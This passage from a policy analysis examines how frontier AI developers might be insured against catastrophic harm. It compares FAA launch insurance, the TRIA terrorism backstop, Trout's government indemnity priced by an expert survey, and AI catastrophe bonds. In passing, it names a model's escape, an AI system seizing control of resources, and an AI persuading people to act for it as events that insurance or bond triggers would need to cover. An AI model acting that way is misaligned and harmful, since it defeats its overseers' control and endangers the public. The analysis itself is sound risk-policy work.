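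GAO also found that FAA had not reconsidered its probability thresholds after changing the method, and in 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation to do so as open. In 1996 FAA reasoned that setting the main threshold at 1 in 1 million would produce a maximum probable loss of zero, so nobody would have to insure. Because Congress was unlikely to have wanted that, FAA chose 1 in 10 million.

In FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), an industry committee asked FAA to move to the 1-in-1-million threshold after all. In the invented example, this would cut the required cover from $30 million to $11.25 million. The committee points out that none of the roughly 1,000 American launches since 1986 has injured an outsider. That record is weak evidence, because there would probably have been no injuries even if each launch had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing one.

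The committee included launch companies, which would save on premiums. Its warning about insurers' capacity is more useful. It considers cover of $300 million to $400 million per operator unreasonable and most likely unachievable across the whole industry, even with decades of launches to study. Insurers told Trout that they might offer an AI developer a similar amount.

### The same calculation for a training run

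If Congress asked an AI regulator to calculate a maximum probable loss before each large training run, the developer could supply some of the information the regulator would need.

| What FAA uses | Closest equivalent for AI | Can the regulator get it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rocket's size and design | Computing power and training method | Yes, before training |
| The ways it can fail, and the chance of each | Misuse, theft, escape and faulty behavior | Partly, from capability tests and security reviews, but with no complete list |
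| The path of the debris | How harm spreads from the first victim | Only for particular scenarios |
| People near the flight path | People whom the model or its users could harm | Planned access gives a rough idea, unless someone steals the model |
| $3 million per casualty | The same figure, plus the cost of lost services | Roughly |
| Cover that ends about 30 days after launch | A date after which the model can do no harm | No |

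The regulator could still make progress on single scenarios, such as a two-week regional blackout. Engineers can estimate what the blackout would cost, but they have much less evidence for estimating the chance that a particular model would help someone cause it. The FAA's program can calculate where a fragment will land because the physics of falling debris is known. No similar theory connects a model's test scores to the chance of an attack on a power grid.

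Timing is also a problem, because nobody can test a model before training it, whereas the FAA can simulate a rocket before anyone fuels it. The first calculation would therefore have to rely on older models and on forecasts of what more computing power will add.

Even with perfect information, the threshold would cause trouble. Suppose a developer has a yearly chance of causing each of these losses:

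| Loss | Yearly chance | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 100 | $1 million |
| $2 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $2 million |
| $50 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $5 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 50,000 | $20 million |

With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the maximum probable loss is $2 billion, the same as Trout's minimum. This threshold excludes the two largest disasters, which account for $25 million of the $28 million in expected losses. The FAA's threshold of 1 in 10 million would include them, but the developer would need $1 trillion of cover. A ceiling would lower the requirement to whatever cover insurers were selling, so the calculation would not affect the amount required.

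Launch regulators can ignore the rarest accidents because debris can hit only a limited number of people. In the invented launch example, the accident with 300 casualties adds about one dollar to the expected cost of the flight. FAA's *Financial Responsibility* warns operators that the maximum probable loss "is NOT the maximum possible loss". Losses above the probable maximum matter little for rockets, but for frontier models they include the catastrophes that led people to propose mandatory insurance.

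An FAA-style calculation would also need expert officials. FAA's space office had 158 staff in August 2024, about two-thirds of them working on licenses, and FAA has blamed limited resources for some of the gaps GAO found. Weil's plan avoids this burden by having insurers judge each model. A regulator could probably set the required amount well enough for thefts, fraud and short outages. It would have to address larger disasters through safety rules, because a required amount of insurance would give little information about them.

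### Whether cover should start before training or before release

The FAA requires separate amounts of insurance for ground operations and flight, and a mandate for AI developers could likewise set separate amounts for training and release. Most harm from AI would probably come after release, when millions of people can use a model and some will misuse it. The danger lasts as long as the model is in use, which favors insuring a developer's continuing operations.

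Some harm happens before a model is released, though. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, Weil's example of a containment failure, happened while OpenAI was testing its models. A policy that covered only customers' use of released models would not have compensated Hugging Face.

Theft before release could be worse, because the thief could run the model without the developer's monitoring and could try to strip out its safeguards. The FAA asks for only $48 million in insurance while Starship is on the ground because an explosion there would mainly threaten people near the pad. A regulator could not safely set a similarly low requirement for an unreleased model, since a thief might do as much damage with it as any customer.

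The duty to insure should therefore begin no later than the start of training. The regulator could set a provisional amount and raise it if tests of the partly trained model revealed dangerous abilities. The FAA can already change the maximum probable loss at any time before the licensed activity ends, and operators must promptly report anything that affects that figure.

It would be harder to deal with an insurer that refuses the increase halfway through training. Unlike a rocket company, which can't launch without cover, a developer that stops training still has a model worth stealing. The law would have to keep the original policy in force while the developer looked for more cover or secured the model. Launch rules are a partial precedent, because nobody may cancel or reduce a launch policy early without giving the FAA 30 days' notice and getting its approval.

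### Cover for each run or for each year

A policy for each training run would tie the premium to one model and give the regulator an obvious moment to check it. But models, unlike launches, overlap. A developer that trains one model a year and keeps each in service for three years would have three policies running at once by the third year. If an agent built on the first model passed a task to the second, and together they disabled a payment network, two insurers could each blame the other's model.

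A yearly policy for the whole developer avoids that dispute. But all the models share one limit, so a $2 billion loss from an old model could leave nothing for a new one. A mandate could follow the launch rules and require the full limit to be available for each accident. Insurers would then have to commit more capital and might offer a lower limit.

Launch licensing has moved away from approving each launch separately. American companies made 154 launches in 2024, and under the rules that have applied to all licenses since March 2026, one license can cover many launches of the same family of rockets from several sites. The insurance requirement still applies to each launch. A similar arrangement would suit AI developers. They could carry yearly cover and also prove, 30 days before each large training run or major release, that their insurer had agreed to it. Weil proposes that a new training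 run reopen the yearly policy, and this rule would also make the developer wait for the insurer's answer.

With yearly cover, the legislature must also decide whether each policy pays for harm that happens during its year or for failures that happen during its year. Suppose a thief copies a model in 2027 and uses it in an attack in 2029. Under the first rule, the 2029 insurer pays, provided the developer still has one. Under the second, the 2027 insurer pays, so it must keep capital ready long after the policy year ends. Insurers would charge more for the second kind of policy, but it would protect victims better, because the 2027 policy would still pay even if the developer had gone bankrupt in 2028.

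### Who insures a model already released with open weights

A satellite can fall to Earth years after the launch insurance has ended. The United States remains liable under treaty for damage the satellite causes in other countries, so the government bears the long-term risk that insurers do not cover. No government has made a similar commitment for AI models whose weights anyone can download.

Suppose a developer openly releases a model in 2027, pays $20 million a year to insure it, and goes out of business in 2030. If an attacker uses the model in 2031, nobody is paying for cover. The law could instead require developers to buy ten years of cover at release, which would cost $200 million at the same yearly rate. Anthropic or Google could easily afford that, but it would effectively ban open release by universities and small companies.

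The single payment would at least make the developer consider later harm before publishing. After publication, neither the developer nor its insurer could do much about the risk, because they could not monitor or repair private copies. Other people might also have altered a copy so heavily that a court would hesitate to blame the original developer. Companies that offer open models as a service could insure what their own customers do, but that insurance would not cover harm caused by an attacker who runs a copy on private machines.

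Models released before the mandate began would be even harder to insure. A legislature could require a developer that still exists to insure them, but the developer would be paying for a danger it could no longer reduce, and a foreign developer might ignore the law. If the developer had closed or could not pay, victims would depend on their own insurance or on the state.

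## Terrorism insurance and the state as insurer of last resort

Before September 2001, American business insurance usually covered terrorism at no extra charge, much as many policies now cover AI without mentioning it. The attacks of September 11 cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, of which reinsurers repaid about two-thirds, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers and reinsurers soon began excluding terrorism from commercial policies. Congress responded by creating a backstop, under which the government would pay part of the losses above what private insurers bear. Some recent proposals would create a similar backstop for AI.

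### Whether the exclusions held back building

A bank that lends money for an office tower wants insurance that will repay the loan if the building is destroyed. Terrorism exclusions put construction projects on hold because lenders required the cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). In *Terrorism Risk Insurance*, an analysis for Congress, Webel (2022) describes a wider fear that failed property deals would lead to job losses in related industries.

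This is fairly weak evidence of large economic damage. Congress found only that the lack of cover "could seriously hamper" construction and other business projects. The economy was already weak, so property developers would have postponed some buildings anyway. But individual projects may well have stalled, because lenders could insist on insurance that nobody would sell.

### What the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires

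Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in November 2002. Its current terms are:

- Insurers that sell most kinds of commercial property and liability cover must offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover. The act does not set the price.
- The Treasury secretary must certify the attack. It must cause at least $5 million of insured losses, and the attackers must have meant to coerce the public or the government.
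- The government pays nothing until insured losses for the year exceed $200 million.
- Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines of business.
- The government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above its deductible.
- Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, the government pays no more, and neither do insurers that have met their deductibles.
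- Afterwards, the Treasury recovers some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial policies.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover, whereas an AI mandate would require developers to buy insurance. Federal law does not make any business buy terrorism cover, although a lender may insist on it, and state laws generally require employers' workers' compensation policies to include it. About 60% to 80% of businesses take the cover, depending on the measure (Webel, 2025, *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*).

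The act expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it to 2034 and to raise the certification threshold from $5 million to $10 million starting in 2029 (Roundtable Weekly, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026). The Senate passed its own bill by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). As of September 29, the two chambers still had to settle their differences over thresholds (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026).

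### Who pays for a $50 billion attack

The split depends on which insurers cover the losses from the attack. Suppose ten large insurers share the loss equally, and each collected $15 billion of premiums in the covered lines last year. Each would then have a deductible of $3 billion.

In a $50 billion attack, each of the ten insurers has $5 billion in losses. It pays the $3 billion deductible and 20% of the remaining $2 billion, for a total of $3.4 billion. The Treasury pays the other $1.6 billion. Together, the insurers pay $34 billion and the Treasury pays $16 billion.

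The Treasury must then recover money if insurers have paid less than a set amount, which is $58.7 billion for 2026. It has to collect 140% of the shortfall or of what it paid out, whichever is smaller. After a $50 billion attack, it would have paid out $16 billion, which is less than the shortfall, so it would collect $22.4 billion.

| | $10 billion attack | $50 billion attack | $100 billion attack | $200 billion attack |
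|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers pay | $10 billion | $34 billion | $44 billion | $44 billion |
| Treasury pays at first | Nothing | $16 billion | $56 billion | $56 billion |
| Nobody pays the policyholders | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | $100 billion |
| Treasury must collect afterwards | Nothing | $22.4 billion | $20.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

Taxpayers would ultimately pay nothing for the $50 billion attack. The surcharge would fall on all businesses with eligible policies, including those that turned down terrorism cover, and would come to about 7% of one year's premiums. After a $100 billion attack, taxpayers would bear about $35 billion of the cost unless the Treasury used its power to collect more.

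Under the 2014 rules, a similar $50 billion attack would have left taxpayers with $23 billion in losses after the mandatory recovery, according to *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, a GAO statement to Congress (Naamane, 2025). Congress has since moved that cost to insurers and their customers.

### Insurers with small premiums and large policies

An insurer's deductible is based on its premiums, so one that collects little in premiums but writes large policies qualifies for federal money after a relatively small loss. In 2025 the Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack on Newark, New Jersey. The government would have paid 68% of the losses of captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, and none of the losses of the larger domestic insurers. Warshawsky's *Renew the terrorism risk insurance program* calls for special rules to stop captives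 from exploiting the program.

The same formula would badly weaken the developer-owned mutual that Trout proposes. If six developers each paid it $120 million a year for $2 billion of cover, it would collect $720 million and have a deductible of $144 million. On a $2 billion claim, the mutual would pay about $515 million and the government nearly $1.5 billion, so the members would have much less reason to inspect one another. An AI backstop should therefore start at a fixed amount of loss, set high enough to keep the insurer's own money at risk.

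### The case against free reinsurance, and the reply

Insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's promise under TRIA to share terrorism losses. Between 2003 and 2025, insurers other than captives earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums. By September 2025, the Treasury had not certified an attack or paid a claim.

Critics argue that this free reinsurance is a subsidy and weakens the incentive to reduce risk. An insurer bears only 20 cents of each dollar of loss above its deductible. If better security at a building cut those expected losses by $10 million, the insurer would save $2 million, so it could not offer the owner a larger discount than that. The surcharge after an attack does not correct this, because careful and careless businesses both pay it. CSIS reports that *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which broadly favors government involvement in AI insurance, makes this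 criticism and cites evidence of moral hazard.

The objection is probably stronger for AI than for terrorism, because a frontier developer controls more of the risk. It decides how to train a model, how to guard it and when to release it. The owner of an office tower has less control over the risk of an attack, since terrorists can pick another target or change their methods.

Supporters of TRIA reply that without the backstop there would be little private cover to weaken. Their best evidence comes from the end of 2014, when the program lapsed for 12 days. Exclusions insurers had already filed with regulators took effect automatically and made terrorism cover "effectively unavailable" across the country, according to *Crapo joins bipartisan group of lawmakers to introduce legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. The senator was promoting an extension, and a 12-day gap is weak evidence of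 how insurers would behave if the program ended for good. But Naamane also expects that many insurers would limit their cover or leave some markets.

Even without government support, competition might keep ordinary shops and warehouses insured against terrorism, though owners of Manhattan skyscrapers would probably find it much harder to get cover. Insurers make no separate charge for about a third of the terrorism cover inside broader policies, which Webel takes as a sign that they see little risk from some customers. US property and casualty insurers also have about twice as much surplus as in early 2002, after inflation.

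Congress created TRIA as a temporary, three-year program, but it is now 24 years old. Private insurers have taken on more of the risk in that time, as their deductible has risen from 7% to 20% of premiums and the federal share of losses above it has fallen from 90% to 80%. But Webel finds little sign of a private market that could take over completely.

### What TRIA leaves out

Even with the backstop, insurers avoid covering the most destructive attacks. Most commercial policies exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological damage, whatever its cause. Workers' compensation is the main exception. TRIA requires only that terrorism cover match the rest of the policy, so it can exclude the same damage. A law that made insurers offer AI cover on the same terms as their other cover would leave a similar gap, which is why Trout's mandate forbids particular exclusions.

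TRIA itself would not apply to most AI disasters. Criminals who used a model to black out a city for ransom would not be trying to coerce the government, and a model's accidental escape would not be an act of terrorism. Naamane lists similar obstacles to covering cyberattacks, which may not be violent and may damage servers abroad.

The Treasury's 2026 exercise used a scenario closer to an AI disaster, an attack on data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, that also disrupted their cloud services. Insurers estimated losses of about $14.5 billion, nearly 90% of them from cyber insurance, and the government would initially have paid about a third of the total. The estimate leaves out small insurers and most liability claims, but it shows how damage to one supplier can lead to claims from businesses across the country.

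### Two proposals for an AI backstop

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses and introduce it in stages. It prefers the nuclear law's layered structure to TRIA's terms, so that the government pays only after the industry has. It cites a sketch from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* in which private insurers would cover about $500 million and an industry-funded pool would add an amount in the low tens of billions.

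If the pool held $30 billion, insurers would pay $0.5 billion of a $50 billion disaster, the pool $30 billion and the government $19.5 billion. In a $1 trillion disaster, the government would pay 97%. The layers protect incentives well for losses up to about $30 billion. Above that, government coverage is free, as it is under TRIA, unless Congress charges for it.

CSIS also wants the law to define in advance which AI failures count, how large the losses must be, and which official decides. It points to Merck's claim for losses from the NotPetya cyberattack, which insurers disputed by citing an exclusion for acts of war. The parties settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack and a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. AI disasters could produce worse disputes, since investigators may not be able to tell whether thousands of losses came from one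 faulty model or from many careless users.

CSIS argues that Congress can't size the backstop responsibly without data on AI incidents, so it proposes building an incident database first. The database would help with the lower layers but reveal less about the top one, because there may be no catastrophes to record. CSIS adds that if private insurers can cope on their own, the backstop would cost nothing because it would never pay. But a guarantee that never pays a claim can still weaken developers' incentives, and a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion payment has an expected cost of $100 million a year.

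Weil suggests a backstop for losses too large for private insurers. He notes that Congress chose TRIA's $100 billion limit and can set the one for AI "to match the peril". If a disaster cost $16 trillion, as he estimates COVID-19 did, an 80% federal share would be $12.8 trillion, nearly two years of federal spending. The government could borrow much of that if the rest of the economy still worked. A higher limit would help victims but would not itself give developers a reason to be careful. Weil relies on other measures for that, such as making developers share liability and punishing near misses.

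### Trout's compulsory indemnity from the government

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that developers pay the government in advance for acting as insurer of last resort. He argues that the government already insures the public against disasters for free, because it cannot credibly refuse to help victims or rescue a vital industry. A fee would make developers bear some of that cost.

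Under his plan, anyone training a model above a certain level of effective compute would have to buy an indemnity, a promise that the government would pay for the disasters the indemnity covered. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the training methods. An agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts surveyed each year would estimate how likely it was. If a training run of a certain size had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, its fee would be $100 million.

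Unlike a private insurer, the government would not refuse to sell coverage. The requirement could therefore stop a developer only if the fee was too high, not because insurers were short of capital. Trout prefers a direct indemnity to reinsurance because the government would charge the developer the fee directly, rather than through an insurer's pricing.

Trout criticizes the old federal nuclear fee because it depended only on a reactor's power, so it rewarded no precaution besides lower power. His own fee could have the same fault, since he recommends basing it on effective compute. Two developers with equally large runs would pay the same even if one guarded its model far better. Trout also mentions individual fees, which would fix this, but the experts would then need to know how careful each developer was, information that private insurers also lack.

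### How the Bayesian Truth Serum rewards honest answers

Experts have little reason to think hard about a survey, and nobody can check their answers against a disaster that may never happen. Trout would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn the most for answers that are more common than the group predicted.

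Take a survey that asks whether the chance of a certain disaster is high or low. Of 100 experts, 60 have seen worrying test results and answer "high". They predict that 50% of the group will say the same. The other 40 answer "low" and predict that 33% will say "high". The score for an answer is

ln(share who gave it / average predicted share)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the average is a geometric mean.

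| Answer | Share who gave it | Average prediction | Score | Payment at $10,000 a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 42.5% | +0.34 | $3,400 |
| Low | 40% | 56% | −0.34 | −$3,400 |

Experts do better by answering honestly because they treat their own evidence as a clue to what others have seen. An expert with worrying results expects such results to be more common than colleagues without them will predict. Suppose she thinks there is a 75% chance that 60% of the group has seen worrying results, and a 25% chance that only 20% has. If the others answer honestly, she can expect to gain about $1,100 by saying "high" and to lose about $1,900 by saying "low". Experts who have seen nothing worrying do better by saying "low", even though they lose money in this survey. The full method also pays for accurate predictions, which gives experts a reason to make them carefully.

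The payments do not depend on whether the disaster happens, which makes the method attractive for rare events. However, honesty is an expert's best strategy only if enough of the others are honest too. Trout says existing studies fit the theory, but the method needs more tests.

### Shared errors and developers' interests

The method rewards experts for answering sincerely, but they can still all be wrong. If everyone relies on the same misleading safety test, they may agree on a 1-in-10,000 risk when the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The payments would look normal, and the fee would be $100 million instead of $1 billion. The survey would also miss any disaster the government did not think to ask about.

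Developers have a more direct reason to give low answers. If the fee is proportional to the average of 100 estimates, a developer that answers zero can cut the fee by about 1%, saving $1 million on a $100 million fee. In the example, a dishonest answer costs only about $3,000, so the government would have to make the payments more than 300 times larger to outweigh the saving. An independent expert could then lose over $1 million for an honest answer that was less common than predicted, so the larger payments would have to apply only to developers.

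Trout's better solution is to leave a developer's estimates out when calculating its own fee. That removes the developer's reason to understate its own risk, but gives it a reason to exaggerate its rivals'. Trout welcomes this as a check on collusion, since each developer could gain by breaking an agreement to keep the estimates low. But exaggeration could also push the fees too high. He would limit both problems by making sure most respondents were independent, fining collusion and rewarding people who reported it. Independent respondents may be hard to find in a small field where many experts work with developers or hope to, and some others want to stop frontier development altogether.

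Trout recommends spending the fees on safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they wanted, and the government would add more when many developers backed the same project. Under the formula he has in mind, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers each gave $1.2 million, the project would get $30 million, including $24 million from the government. If one developer gave $6 million alone, the government would add nothing. Developers could cheat by secretly funding each other's projects, so this scheme would need policing too.

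Money spent on research would not be available to pay claims. The government would have to tax or borrow to pay for a large disaster, as it would under TRIA. Safety research may still be a better use of the fees, because even $600 million a year would take more than 1,600 years to reach $1 trillion.

### When no payment can compensate

Compensation works after a hurricane because people elsewhere can still supply builders, materials and hospital beds. If an engineered pandemic killed a tenth of the population and shut down much of the economy, the government could send money to the survivors, but they could buy only what was still being produced. The payments could spread the losses more fairly, but they couldn't restore what the country as a whole had lost. Weil points out that in the worst disasters, the legal system might not function well enough to award damages.

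After human extinction there would be nobody to pay, and Trout accepts that governments, too, are judgment-proof against this risk. He therefore describes his fee for extinction risk as a Pigouvian tax instead of insurance. Such a tax charges people for the harm their activity is expected to do to others. The fee's only purpose would be to make extinction less likely.

If extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion, as in the drug-trial example, a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing it would carry an $80 billion fee. A developer that could not pay would not be allowed to start. The tax therefore avoids one weakness of liability, which cannot make a developer pay more than it owns. But the tax depends entirely on the survey, and experts who disagree by a factor of 100 about ordinary AI risks are unlikely to agree more closely about extinction.

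A moral objection would remain even if the estimates were better. A developer that expected to earn $100 billion could pay the $80 billion and go ahead, and the people it put at risk would have no say. A legislature might accept that for a very small risk, as it accepts some deaths from traffic and pollution. If it considers the risk unacceptable at any price, it needs to forbid the training run.

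## Catastrophe bonds: raising the money from investors

A developer that cannot buy $2 billion of insurance might raise the money from investors instead. Insurers already do this for hurricanes and earthquakes by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposed that frontier developers do the same. Daniel Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he might gain from such a market.

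### How a catastrophe bond works

The company that wants protection, known as the sponsor, arranges the bond in these steps:

1. The sponsor sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to run the bond.
2. Investors buy the bond, and the vehicle puts their money into safe assets such as US government debt.
3. Each year the sponsor pays the vehicle a sum much like an insurance premium. The vehicle passes it on to the investors, along with whatever the safe assets earn.
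4. If an event meets the conditions in the contract, called the trigger, the vehicle releases some or all of the money to pay for losses. The investors lose that part of their principal.
5. If no such event happens before the bond matures, the investors get all their money back.

In 2023 the insurer AXIS sold a two-year bond against large cyber shocks. Dey reported that the bond would pay investors 9.75% a year on top of the return on the Treasury fund holding their money. If that fund earned 4%, an investor who put in $10 million would receive $1.375 million a year but could lose the whole $10 million.

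The main advantage of a catastrophe bond for victims is that the money is set aside before the disaster, in safe assets that should keep their value even if AI companies collapse. But the bond's terms would need to require payment directly to victims, because part of any payment to a bankrupt developer might go to its suppliers.

A catastrophe bond ties up a dollar of investors' money for each dollar of cover. This is wasteful for independent risks, because an insurer can pool them and hold less money. But AI is hard to insure because its losses are correlated, and an insurer would need to hold nearly the full amount to cover those, so a bond ties up little extra money.

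### The record of cyber bonds

Investors held $67.6 billion of catastrophe bonds in late November 2026, according to the front page of the trade publication Artemis, *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*. Nearly all of that money covers natural disasters. The closest precedent for AI is the cyber bond. The main series of cyber bonds totaled only $1.235 billion at the end of 2025, according to AM Best, a rating agency cited in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. That was about 2% of the market.

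The insurer Beazley sold the first cyber catastrophe bond privately in January 2023. It then sold four larger ones that big investors could resell to each other, for $140 million, $160 million, $210 million and $300 million, according to Artemis' *PoleStar Re 2026-1 cyber cat bond signals Beazley’s expanding growth*. The first of those four matured in January 2026, as the Bermuda Stock Exchange's *Delisting of PoleStar Re Ltd Series 2024-1 Class A* (2026) records. The CrowdStrike failure happened during that bond's life, but two years is too short to learn much about rare disasters.

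Part of Beazley's $300 million deal shows how investors price such a risk. As first offered, one $50 million portion would cover a share of Beazley's losses between $500 million and $600 million from a single event. If an event cost Beazley $550 million, halfway through that band, the investors would lose half their principal. Artemis put the yearly chance of any loss at 2.33% and the expected loss at 2.05% of principal. It reported that Beazley was offering to pay investors 10.75% to 11.75%.

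Investors usually prefer exposure to one rare, extreme event over many smaller ones, according to market participants interviewed by the Geneva Association (2024). In July 2026 the investment manager Man Group told investors that bond terms limited in this way should protect existing cyber bonds from the turbulence around Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news*. The losses these terms exclude fall on someone else. If criminals used one AI model for 1,000 unconnected attacks that each cost an insurer $2 million, the insurer would lose $2 billion, but a bond that covers only losses above $500 million per event would pay nothing. However, Chubb had already sold a cyber bond that adds up losses from several events, so investors will sometimes accept the wider risk.

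### Reti and Weil's calculation

Reti and Weil suggest that developers might issue bonds voluntarily, because they already face lawsuits, or that regulators could make a minimum amount of bond cover a condition of a license. They work out the price from two numbers. They assume an expected loss of 2% of the money held each year, and they multiply this by 4 to 6 to get the extra return that would attract investors to an unfamiliar risk. The yearly payment is then

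2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the money in the vehicle. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support between $357 million (at 14%) and $500 million (at 10%), which Reti and Weil round to $350 million to $500 million. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

Reti and Weil's multiple looks realistic. Analysts normally divide the whole payment by the expected loss, which gives a range of 5 to 7. AM Best's figures for Beazley's latest bond are 5.1 to 8.5, compared with an average of 2.97 for property bonds in 2025.

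The 2% is much less secure. Beazley can set the point at which its bond starts to pay by using a model of its own cyber policies, and can raise or lower that point until the expected loss suits investors. No comparable model can tell a developer which trigger would produce an expected loss of 2%. If the true figure were different, the same multiples would give very different results:

| Expected loss per year | Yearly payment | Money that $50 million a year supports | Yearly cost of $2 billion |
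|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% to 3.5% | $1.4 billion to $2 billion | $50 million to $70 million |
| 2% (Reti and Weil) | 10% to 14% | $357 million to $500 million | $200 million to $280 million |
| 5% | 25% to 35% | $143 million to $200 million | $500 million to $700 million |

The first bonds would add little cover, even on Reti and Weil's figures. They would give all five developers together about as much cover as insurers might already sell to one of them, and a disaster at any one could use it up. For each developer to meet Trout's $2 billion minimum separately, the five would need $10 billion of bonds. That is eight times the value of the cyber bonds outstanding at the end of 2025 and about 15% of the catastrophe bond market.

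Rich developers are unlikely to issue catastrophe bonds voluntarily. At an expected loss of 2% a year, a $2 billion bond would cover an average of $40 million in losses a year but cost the developer $200 million to $280 million a year. A mandate that also accepted trust funds or letters of credit would therefore probably lead to few bonds, except from developers too small to use those alternatives.

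### What should trigger a payment

Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger, without choosing one.

| Trigger | Speed | Accuracy | Effect on the developer's incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages that a court awards against the developer | Slow, perhaps years | High, since payment follows what the developer owes | Strong if investors can judge that developer's risk |
| A measured event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above a set amount | Fast | Low if the measurement misses real harm or counts harmless events | Depends on what the bond measures |
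| Total losses from AI across the industry | Moderate, since someone must add up the losses | Moderate, since nobody has to identify the responsible company | Weak, since careful and careless developers share the result |

A court trigger fits liability best, but litigation can take much longer than the two-year term of a bond. Merck's dispute with its insurers over NotPetya lasted more than six years. If a blackout happened in the last month of a bond, the vehicle would have to either keep the investors' money long after the bond should have matured or return it before victims had won their case. Investors would charge for the possible delay.

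Measured triggers work well for earthquakes, because instruments can record the shaking within minutes and nobody disputes what caused it. But the Climate and Community Institute's *Development, Debt, and Disaster Risk in ‘Nature’s Casino’* criticizes catastrophe bonds for often leaving places without money after a disaster that did not meet the bond's exact conditions. The nearest working example for AI is the reinsurer Hannover Re's bond against cloud outages, whose latest issue was for $35 million, according to Reinsurance News. Cloud outages and regional blackouts are both fairly easy to measure, but before an AI bond could pay out for a blackout, someone would also have to establish that an AI model caused it.

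Commenters on the proposal raised similar problems. An AI system might control money held in a human's name or persuade a person to act for it, and several developers' models might work together. One commenter objected that the worst catastrophes would leave no courts and no one to measure anything. That is true of extinction, but not of a $2 billion loss, which is roughly what these bonds could pay for.

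An industry-wide trigger avoids arguments about whose model was responsible. But if five developers contribute equally to the risk and one halves its share, the chance of a payout falls by only about a tenth, so the price of that developer's bond should fall by about the same proportion instead of half. The first cyber bond with an industry-wide trigger appeared in late 2023, according to GARP (2025), an association of risk managers.

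Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers. A measured technical failure would move the money into escrow, and a court's finding of liability would release it. This would stop the vehicle from returning the money to investors too early, but victims would still have to wait for the court. A better version might pay a small part immediately for urgent needs, but investors would accept this only if they knew in advance how much they could lose to a mistaken payment.

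### Investors would lose on their AI shares too

Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because a hurricane rarely moves the stock market, but a disaster caused by AI probably would. Reti and Weil acknowledge that the bonds would lose money just as AI shares fell, which might put some investors off.

One reply is that an investor could collect the payments on an AI bond while betting against technology shares, but this hedge would be expensive. An investor with $10 million in a bond that pays 12% above the return on the safe assets receives an extra $1.2 million a year. If a disaster would cut AI shares by 25%, the investor would have to bet against $40 million of them to recover the $10 million. In a year when the shares rose 10%, that bet would lose $4 million, more than three times the extra payment on the bond. Options would limit the loss, but they also cost money every year.

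The most natural buyers are therefore investors who own few technology shares. Other investors would want a higher return, so a multiple based on cyber bonds looks somewhat optimistic. Cyber bonds carry some of the same risk, though, because a large cyberattack could also hurt the stock market.

### The safety index

Insurers can send their own engineers to a developer, but most bond investors would rely on someone else's assessment. Reti and Weil propose a Catastrophic Risk Index that would score each developer's safety practices. The developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that falls as its score improves. Organizations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute already test models for dangerous abilities, and Reti and Weil hope an industry group or standards body will combine this work into one index.

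If a better score cut a developer's rate from 14% to 10%, the developer would save $80 million a year on a $2 billion bond, enough to pay for a good deal of safety work. It would save only $4 million a year on a $100 million bond, which is about the most that one developer's $10 million would support. The incentive therefore depends on a market much larger than the one Reti and Weil expect at first.

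Some evidence suggests that investors charge less when insurers are open about their risks. Chubb paid 6.7 times the expected loss on its 2024 cyber bond and 5.4 times on its latest one. AM Best thinks such price falls may owe more to insurers explaining their portfolios and models than to the novelty wearing off. On a $2 billion bond with an expected loss of 2%, the same fall in the multiple would save $52 million a year. Using a bond to reward safer behavior is harder. GARP describes a $600 million North Carolina bond from 2025 as the first to include an incentive to reduce damage before a disaster, after several earlier attempts failed. People also know far more about protecting houses from storms than about preventing an AI catastrophe.

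Reti and Weil compare the index to credit ratings. The comparison is awkward, because rating agencies had the same conflict of interest that Weil's July essay criticizes in private auditors. An index would need funding and assessors that the developers did not control. Turning a score into a price would also require deciding how much each safeguard reduces the chance of a payout, which is a problem insurers face too.

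Reti and Weil expect the index to reduce even the risk of extinction. It might do so if its designers gave weight to precautions against extinction. Investors, like insurers, would have little reason to demand that, because investors can lose no more than they put in.

### Whether unsold bonds would reveal the danger

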